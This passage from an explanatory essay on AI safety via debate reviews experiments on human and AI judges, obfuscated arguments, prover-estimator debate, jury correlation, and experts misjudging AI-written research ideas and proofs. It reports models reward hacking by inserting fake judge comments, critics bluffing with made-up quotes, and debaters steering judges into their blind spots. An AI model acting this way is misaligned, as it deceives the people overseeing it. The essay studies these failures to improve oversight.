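Over 448 debates, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while over 448 consultancies, in which a single AI argued for one side, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. In debates, the wrong side won only 30% of the time.

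People with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were 5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally accurate after a debate, at 71% and 69%.

Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had said 50% every time.

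Part of this difference may be due to who took part. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' initial accuracy was almost the same as in the consultancies, so they did not know much more about the claims. But after being selected this way and having had practice, they may well have been better at weighing arguments.

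### Debate without a hidden text

The experiments by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, involved 507 people recruited online. The questions were about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and planets around other stars. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each question in three messages each of up to 100 words. The models had no source to quote from, and the experimenters told participants not to look anything up. The models' main advantage was knowing more about the subjects.

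Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded research into them and then concluded they were not viable. After a debate or a consultancy, participants chose again.

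In the debate on this question, one model brought up Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The other objected that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Mentioning Concorde gave readers who had forgotten about it the fact they needed to answer the question, if they believed it.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
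|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy, then the same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, and the small decline after consultancy is not. This does not establish that debate works better, because the groups started from different points. The debate group began at 41%, which is worse than guessing, so people could have improved just by guessing. A larger share of the consultancy group also held the correct general belief, 60% compared with 51%.

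It is fairer to compare the groups' final accuracy. After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. The difference is about 9 percentage points, but with samples this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24, so debate may have had no advantage. Carro and colleagues do not report a test of this difference for human judges. The direct comparison they report is between the two debate groups.

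Two other groups read debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy started near 50% and rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain is significant alone. Across all three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. Their final accuracy was about 10 points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that could still just barely be due to chance.

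A clearer difference appears when we count the right answers people gave up separately from the wrong answers they corrected. The figures below come from the main debate group in Carro and colleagues' study and the people with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study.

| Study | Right answers abandoned: debate | Right answers abandoned: consultancy | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy |
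|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 11% | 44% | 35% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 13% | 36% | 43% | 42% |

In both studies, people corrected their mistakes about equally often whether they heard a debate or only a consultant, but they gave up right answers about three or four times as often with only a consultant. Including the two further debate groups raises the debate figure from 11% to 16%, still far below the 44% for a consultant. An opponent seems to help mainly by making people harder to talk out of something true. However, the sceptics in the COVID-19 study reacted similarly to both formats.

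People's prior beliefs still influenced their judgments after a debate. Among those who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Among those who started with the correct general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

Confidence rose most after consultancy, where accuracy did not improve. People were 73% confident on average, but only 49% of them were right. After a debate, average confidence was 68% and accuracy was 58%, so people were still overconfident, but less so. Very confident judgments were more reliable. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

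To test whether people had learned something more general, Carro and colleagues asked one group a related question instead of the debated one. For example, someone might read the debate about American policy and then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This group's accuracy was 58%, practically the same as for people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit carries over.

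The evidence that the benefit of a debate carries over to a second question is weak. The result was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two debate groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. But some carryover would make sense, because the experimenters had told the debaters to base every argument on the same general claim. Anyone who learned about Concorde in the first debate could use what they learned to answer the second question.

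### Voting and discussion

Several people might judge a debate better than one. Carro and colleagues took participants who had read the same debate but never met, put them into groups of three after the fact, and counted each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43% of the 72 groups before the debate and in 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65%, a difference of two groups.

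Simple probability explains much of this. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3-2p)$$

Individual readers were right about 59% of the time after a debate, and the formula gives 63% for a majority vote among them. Before the debate they were right 48% of the time, and the formula gives 47% for a vote. Voting therefore makes a group more accurate than its members if they are usually right, but less accurate if they are usually wrong. It also helps less when people make the same mistakes, as Zhou's panel of AI judges did.

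Discussion after the debate did not help. In one experiment, two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy went from 54% to 57%, which could be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

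These discussions were very different from the card puzzle, where someone who had found the answer could prove it to the rest of the group. Someone who remembered that the United States had banned supersonic flights could only say so, and the others had to decide whether to believe it, because the group didn't have the information to prove the answer.

### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the same debates to several AI models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates, though that drop could be due to chance. It also fell from 84% to 77% after consultancies. Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

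The order of the arguments strongly influenced the small models. Llama 3.1 was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% of the time when it came second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* describes the opposite bias, towards whoever spoke second, in debates where the speakers took turns. Experimenters can cancel such biases by showing each debate in both orders, but the judges are still responding to more than the arguments.

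Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to stick with whichever belief it was assigned. When that belief was false, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% afterwards. The researchers had told the model both to respond from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may reflect how it follows instructions more than how it evaluates evidence.

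Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority were far more likely to change their answer than copies in the majority, whether or not they were right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mixture of models caused the improvement.

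AI judges did better in other studies. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 70% of debates, the same as people. It was right after 79% when it had instructions to imitate the people in the study and the debaters knew whom it was imitating. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges that could not see the story were right 48% of the time without help and 76% of the time after debate.

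### Does debate work by passing on facts?

The human experiments give a fairly consistent picture of debate compared with consultancy, but not of how much debate helps overall.

| Study | Debaters | What only the debaters had | Right before or without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
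| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | A story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Web sources | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | General knowledge | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy in every comparison except the one with the weak GPT-4 debaters of 2023. Their accuracy after debate was far higher when debaters could quote from a story the judges couldn't see. Judges in those experiments started with almost no relevant information, and the quotes were guaranteed to be genuine. In the other two studies, people already had beliefs about the subject and had to decide whether the debaters' facts were true.

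Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This would explain why AI judges gained a lot from debate when the story was hidden from them but little on questions about science and technology, most of which they could already answer.

A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues is the main comparison in which judges had the same information as the debaters. The judges were AI models, and their disadvantage was being weaker than the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer the question directly, and it could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging debates may also be an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions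 directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a related set-up in which an AI judge sees a problem and a proposed answer and, in debate, also sees a critic's argument. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage. The critic apparently has to know something the judge does not, even if only where the mistake is.

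In the experiment with human debaters, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. The number of facts revealed therefore cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy. A consultant chooses every quote to support one answer, but in a debate the opponent can add passages that the first speaker left out. Michael and colleagues also suggest that judges learn from unchallenged claims, since a claim is more likely to be true if a well-informed opponent does not dispute it, even when no quote supports it.

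The quality of the available evidence matters too. Rahman and colleagues found accurate web sources easily but often had to search unreliable sites for misleading ones, so the true side may have had better evidence. The results could be different for questions on which the best available sources are wrong.

None of these human experiments included a group that saw the facts from both sides without the arguments, so they cannot show how much the arguing itself contributed. They also did not test people who already had all the relevant facts and disagreed only about what followed from them. Michael and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to gaps in reasoning ability, to political or ethical questions, or to judges with strong prior views. The COVID-19 study has since tested such judges, with encouraging but less clear results for sceptics.

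The true side may also have won partly because the debaters knew which side was true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* reports that, on questions of opinion, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. In the story experiments, both debaters had read the text, so the one with the wrong answer usually had to argue against what it had read. If both models believed the same wrong answer, this advantage would go to the false side.

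## How can the false side win a debate?

In the human experiments described so far, the side with the wrong answer won between 12% and 42% of the debates. Most of the AI debaters had not been specifically trained to persuade a judge. Such training would reward an AI for whatever persuades the judge. For an AI defending a wrong answer, that could mean using a more impressive style, making an argument too long for anyone to check, or exploiting a mistake that the judge predictably makes.

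### A more impressive style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway people who hear both sides. (This is not the Liu who led the quiz experiment.) Language models debated who had committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the stories had blamed most. Each side described the scene, argued its case and then answered the other. The models could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The judges had not read the story.

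The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches using one of four techniques. Each of the 369 participants judged a single debate, in its original or rewritten form, and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, the true side would win about 59% of debates if its own speeches were rewritten and 41% if its opponent's were.

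| Technique | Shift towards the rewritten side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on information that judges heard early | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Technical-sounding language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, since only about a fifth of the judges saw each one. Length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded partly to content.

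Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of a debater that happens to write in one of these styles. The figure may be a better guide to a debater trained against an AI judge, because training also selects for what works on the judge.

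In the detective experiment, the opponent's speeches stayed the same when the other side's changed, so the opponent could not respond to the new style. In a real debate, it could point out the faulty reasoning or write just as impressively. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. The detective experiment shows that judges do not filter out style without help, but it did not test whether an alert opponent could help them.

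Most judges did not notice the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 30% correctly said which side's speeches had been biased, and 11% could name the technique. Judges who identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but some may have called a side biased because they had just voted against it.

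Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing. The truth's advantage is so small that even a modest effect of style could decide which side wins.

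Some judges did much better than this. Among the 242 who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The judges chose what to focus on, so it is unclear whether telling other judges to focus on physical evidence would help them as much.

### An argument too long to check

An honest debater can also lose because the flaw in the false argument is too hard to find. Debate is supposed to let people judge arguments that are too long to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI looks for mistakes. The second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single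 step, which relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program. But this works only if the second AI knows which step to dispute.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which people debated physics questions. They found ways to counter several simpler tricks. For example, they countered ambiguous statements by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy did not know what had been said since, so it could not adjust its meaning to fit. But they had no remedy for what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which is that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

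Here is a small example. Suppose the dishonest debater says that 91 is a prime number. If this were true, 91 would have no divisor from 2 to 9. (If it had a larger one, it would have to have a smaller one as well.) The debater splits this into four claims:

1. Neither 2 nor 3 divides 91.
2. Neither 4 nor 5 divides 91.
3. Neither 6 nor 7 divides 91.
4. Neither 8 nor 9 divides 91.

Only the third claim is false, because 7 × 13 = 91. But the honest debater can know that 91 is not prime without knowing which claim is false. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, according to Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 64, so 91 must have a divisor other than 1 and itself, but this proof does not identify it.

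Anyone can soon find that 7 divides 91. Barnes and Christiano use a much harder example, RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its divisors. If the dishonest debater splits the possible divisors into four ranges, both debaters know that one range contains a divisor, but neither knows which. After five rounds of splitting a range into four and picking one part, they reach one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible final ranges, only one of which contains the smaller divisor. The honest debater has to guess, so they will pick the right range in about one of every 1,024 debates. In the rest, they will end up disputing a true claim that a range contains no divisor.

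Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that divisors of large numbers are known to be hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics questions. As far as they could tell, a debater could make an obfuscated argument about every question they studied, and there was no easy way to find the mistake except by checking every step.

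Judges cannot solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Experts often know an answer from experience, and need a much longer argument to explain it to someone without that experience. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments already had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. A dishonest opponent can insist that such an argument must contain a mistake, without saying where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed. Nearly all the steps in a dishonest argument are correct, so checking some of them may not distinguish it from an honest one, in which every step is correct.

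Requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check may not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a *prover-estimator debate*, in which the honest side does not have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, makes a claim, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely it is to be true. The prover breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover picks one of these and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. If the prover is right about the direction of the error, it gains points, with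 more for a larger error, and the estimator loses the same number.

In the example with four ranges, the estimator knows that exactly one of the four claims is false but not which one, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, and a judge then decides the claim. Three times out of four the claim is true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. One time in four it is false, and the prover loses 0.75 points. The average gain is

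$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.25-\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.75=0$$

The prover could do better only if it knew more than the estimator about where the false claim was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain small using computation comparable to the prover's. Their bound on this computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim in a step, so the prover can break a claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

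These rules also give a dishonest estimator a way to cheat. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains little by challenging any of them. But the estimates are also consistent with exactly one of the 100 steps being wrong, which would make the conclusion certainly false. The estimator can therefore reject a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

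To prevent this, the prover needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on many small probabilities being exactly right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true answer. An argument is ρ-stable if, however these errors are combined,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

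A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion every time. Now suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug found it effective, because 8 out of 12 did. Two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random two of the eight are wrong every time, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always overturned, so ρ is 4. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion would change at most 4% of the time.

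An argument that rests on a single premise is even more stable, with a ρ of 1. An estimator that gives the conclusion only a 50% chance must also give the premise only a 50% chance, and the prover can challenge the premise's estimate directly.

A prover with only an unstable argument loses even when its conclusion is true. A dishonest prover does not benefit from instability, because the guarantee for the honest estimator does not depend on stability. Unstable arguments therefore lower the share of true claims accepted without raising the false acceptance rate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the claims that matter either have mathematical proofs or rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Lean could check the proofs, which often depend on every step, and debate could handle the other claims.

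The first version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of them later found and corrected the error. The acknowledgements also credit the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

The corrected guarantee holds only on average, so the wrong side can still win individual debates. It also assumes that once the debaters reach a question small enough for a person to answer, the person answers it correctly.

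### Mistakes that the judge predictably makes

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate as a game in which the debaters take turns revealing facts. They cannot lie about a fact, because the opponent would expose the lie and the judge could check, but they can choose which facts to reveal. The judge updates correctly on each fact but does not consider that the debater may have chosen it to mislead. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

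If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has time to present, the honest debater wins by presenting all of them. If it depends on even one more, the outcome can be completely wrong.

In this model, the honest debater has an easier task when each fact is independent evidence. Suppose five modest facts each double the odds that a claim is true, and one striking fact divides the odds by eight. From even odds, all six facts together give odds of 32 to 8, or an 80% chance that the claim is true. But in a short debate, the opponent uses the striking fact immediately, while the honest debater has time for only one or two of the modest ones. The last column of the table shows the odds for a judge whose mistaken prior belief starts them at 1 to 16.

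| Facts each side can present | Judge's final belief, starting from even odds | Judge's final belief, starting from odds of 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |

A longer debate solves the first judge's problem but not the second's. The second judge has heard all the evidence by the end and still thinks the claim is probably false.

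Kovařík and Carey also describe questions on which even an unbiased judge can be badly wrong. If a machine is safe only when all twenty of its parts work, the honest debater has to show that each part works, while the opponent can avoid mentioning the parts at all. On other questions, every new fact reverses the conclusion, so the judge keeps siding with whoever spoke last. A debater can also use one turn to raise an objection that takes many turns to answer, and the judge may run out of patience before the answer is complete.

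They suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Llama 3.1 clearly failed this test, since it was right about twice as often when the true side spoke first. We cannot tell from the detective experiment whether people fail it, because no story appeared in both orders.

The failures in this model arise mostly in worst cases, but Kovařík and Carey warn that they might become normal with a biased judge. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. A judge who gets only 5% of questions wrong could then pick the false side in far more than 5% of debates, because a skilled debater would look for a way to make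 the outcome depend on one of those questions. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and others analyse this form of judge hacking theoretically in a 2026 paper and call urgently for solutions.

Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury. This helps if the jurors make different mistakes, because a debater has no single weakness to exploit. But if most of them make the same mistake, a jury is more likely to be wrong than a single judge, as with the majority votes described earlier. On a question that 60% of people get wrong, the majority of seven independent jurors has a 71% chance of being wrong, and the majority of 101 about a 98% chance.

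AI judges tend to share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compared single models with juries of three for deciding whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. If *c* is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaging *K* equally good judges leaves this share of the variance in a single judge's errors:

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, three judges still leave 87% of it, and no number of judges can reduce it below 80%.

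A more varied jury might do better. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels with several models and different personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Panels of three showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Human jurors differ more than copies of a model do, but the research on belief bias and repetition suggests that they share many of their mistakes.

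### Training with an opponent

An AI trained without an opponent can learn to make wrong answers look right, as the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou showed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding an opponent prevents this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not know the right answers and did not change during training.

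In the version without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model played both roles with different instructions, so training improved it at both.

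Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to write comments that looked as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

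With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed related to correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model that Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only about two percentage points, but avoiding a decline may matter more. On questions without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

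The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default when developers train models through debate. They prevented it by capping criticisms at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. But a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

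Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious mistakes. But it was still rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, so it became as combative as a critic told simply to argue against the solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

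Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing, including made-up quotes, and the judge often believed it. Letting the first AI reply to the criticism raised accuracy to nearly what the model had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

A similar experiment had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The model's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them at the start, so Wells and others restricted how long it could reason, which may have made the experiment less realistic. Neither experiment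 varied the difficulty of the problems alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

A critic can also help without being trained to win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic could agree with the proposed solution. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, which was true of three of the five pairs of models that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested. In those pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only from the solution's author, and it rejected correct ones about as often.

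In the other two pairs, the judges also checked the solutions much less often once they had seen a critic's objection. They tended to summarise the objection as an opinion instead of testing whether it was true. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered, or whether the models in the successful pairs were more capable.

Replies to the critic made no measurable difference in this experiment, although they clearly helped the weakened judge in the training experiment. This is likely because Elasky and colleagues' critic gained nothing by bluffing, so replies had less to correct.

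All three teams used problems with known answers so they could measure how often the judge was wrong. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment could also solve about two thirds of the problems alone, which gave it a way to check the debaters' claims. A person judging a claim about an AI's aims may have no such check, and an honest debater may struggle to convince them. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made only slow progress at convincing the judge.

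## Do experts judge AI research and philosophy more reliably?

Most of the judges so far were students or members of the public, but specialists would review a serious claim about AI alignment. Expertise protects people from some tricks, such as the irrelevant remarks about the brain and the meaningless equations described earlier. But experts only had to recognise padding to see through those. An argument about an open question may be much harder to judge, because the expert doesn't know the answer either.

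Researchers have seldom given experts true and false AI-written claims argued with equal effort, so there is no good estimate of experts' truth advantage. However, several studies can be used to compare experts' first impressions of AI-written work with what people found when they tested it or checked it in detail.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed 43 research ideas from written proposal to finished project. The ideas came from their 2024 study, in which 49 researchers and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models across seven topics, such as coding, safety and social bias. Seventy-nine specialists rated the proposals without knowing their source and, on average, preferred the AI system's.

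The AI system had made far more attempts than the human authors. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it produced 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. As in Zhou's experiments, this kind of selection can favour attempts that merely look good.

In the second study, 43 researchers each spent up to three months carrying out one idea. They could choose the topic, but Si and colleagues assigned the idea at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The AI system had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers worked for 103 hours on average and wrote short papers about the results. A panel of 58 specialists then reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

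| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Overall ratings fell by 2.0 points for the AI ideas and 0.6 for the human ones, and the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more on all four measures. This suggests that specialists overrate AI ideas when they have only a proposal to read. The AI ideas also ended up rated below the human ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

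Ratings of novelty and excitement are partly a matter of taste, but the specialists who rated the proposals for effectiveness were predicting how an experiment would turn out. They gave the AI ideas an average of 6.0, which on the scale for finished projects means that a method noticeably improves on existing ones in some tests. The finished projects got 4.1, which is between "mostly ineffective" and "mixed results".

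The specialists' first ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between the first and later overall ratings was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With so few ideas, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

Poor execution does not seem to explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell more than the human ideas' ratings. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113 for the human ideas, but reviewers found the code equally good in both groups and the projects equally faithful to the original plans. The researchers changed about three details per project, such as which dataset or model to use. In six projects with AI ideas, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these ideas had received high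 ratings largely because it proposed having native speakers judge a model's answers, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that such an evaluation was missing. Even without these six projects, the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more.

The more likely explanation is that reviewers could now see the results. Specialists who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Nearly all reviewers of the finished papers considered whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs, which readers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Reviewers could have found some problems in the proposals. For example, one AI idea called for a dataset of ethical dilemmas, and the researcher who had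 to carry out the idea discovered that no such dataset exists.

Reviewers spent an average of 52 minutes on each finished project. They could find the weaknesses so quickly only because someone had already spent about 100 hours running the experiments.

### Convincing proofs that were wrong

A mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so experts should rely less on their impressions. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new conjectures from their own speciality, a branch of mathematics about choosing the best combination of items. They designed the conjectures to be easy enough for a strong student to solve within a day, and gave the model one or two related papers for each but no hints about the solution.

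GPT-5's proofs were nearly correct for three of the five problems and wrong for the other two. The two specialists who had invented the problems checked the proofs. Even to them, the wrong ones "initially appeared plausible and even convincing", and they found the deep flaws only when they examined the proofs in detail. They do not report how many hours this took, but checking was slow enough that they limited the study to five problems and one model.

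On one of the failed problems, GPT-5 proposed the method that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. They had expected the problem to be fairly easy, and later realised that their method might not be enough. The flawed proof had supported something they already believed, which may have made it more convincing, as in the experiments on belief bias.

Detailed checking also changed their minds when GPT-5 was right. On another problem, it reached a different result from the one they had conjectured. They read its proof step by step, as they had when they found the errors in the bad proofs, and accepted that their conjecture was false.

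Superficial signs were less reliable. In one of the nearly correct proofs, GPT-5 relied on a "standard mask bound", a name neither author had heard. It looked invented, but the result GPT-5 drew from it was correct. In the same proof, GPT-5 used an inequality without mentioning the condition it requires.

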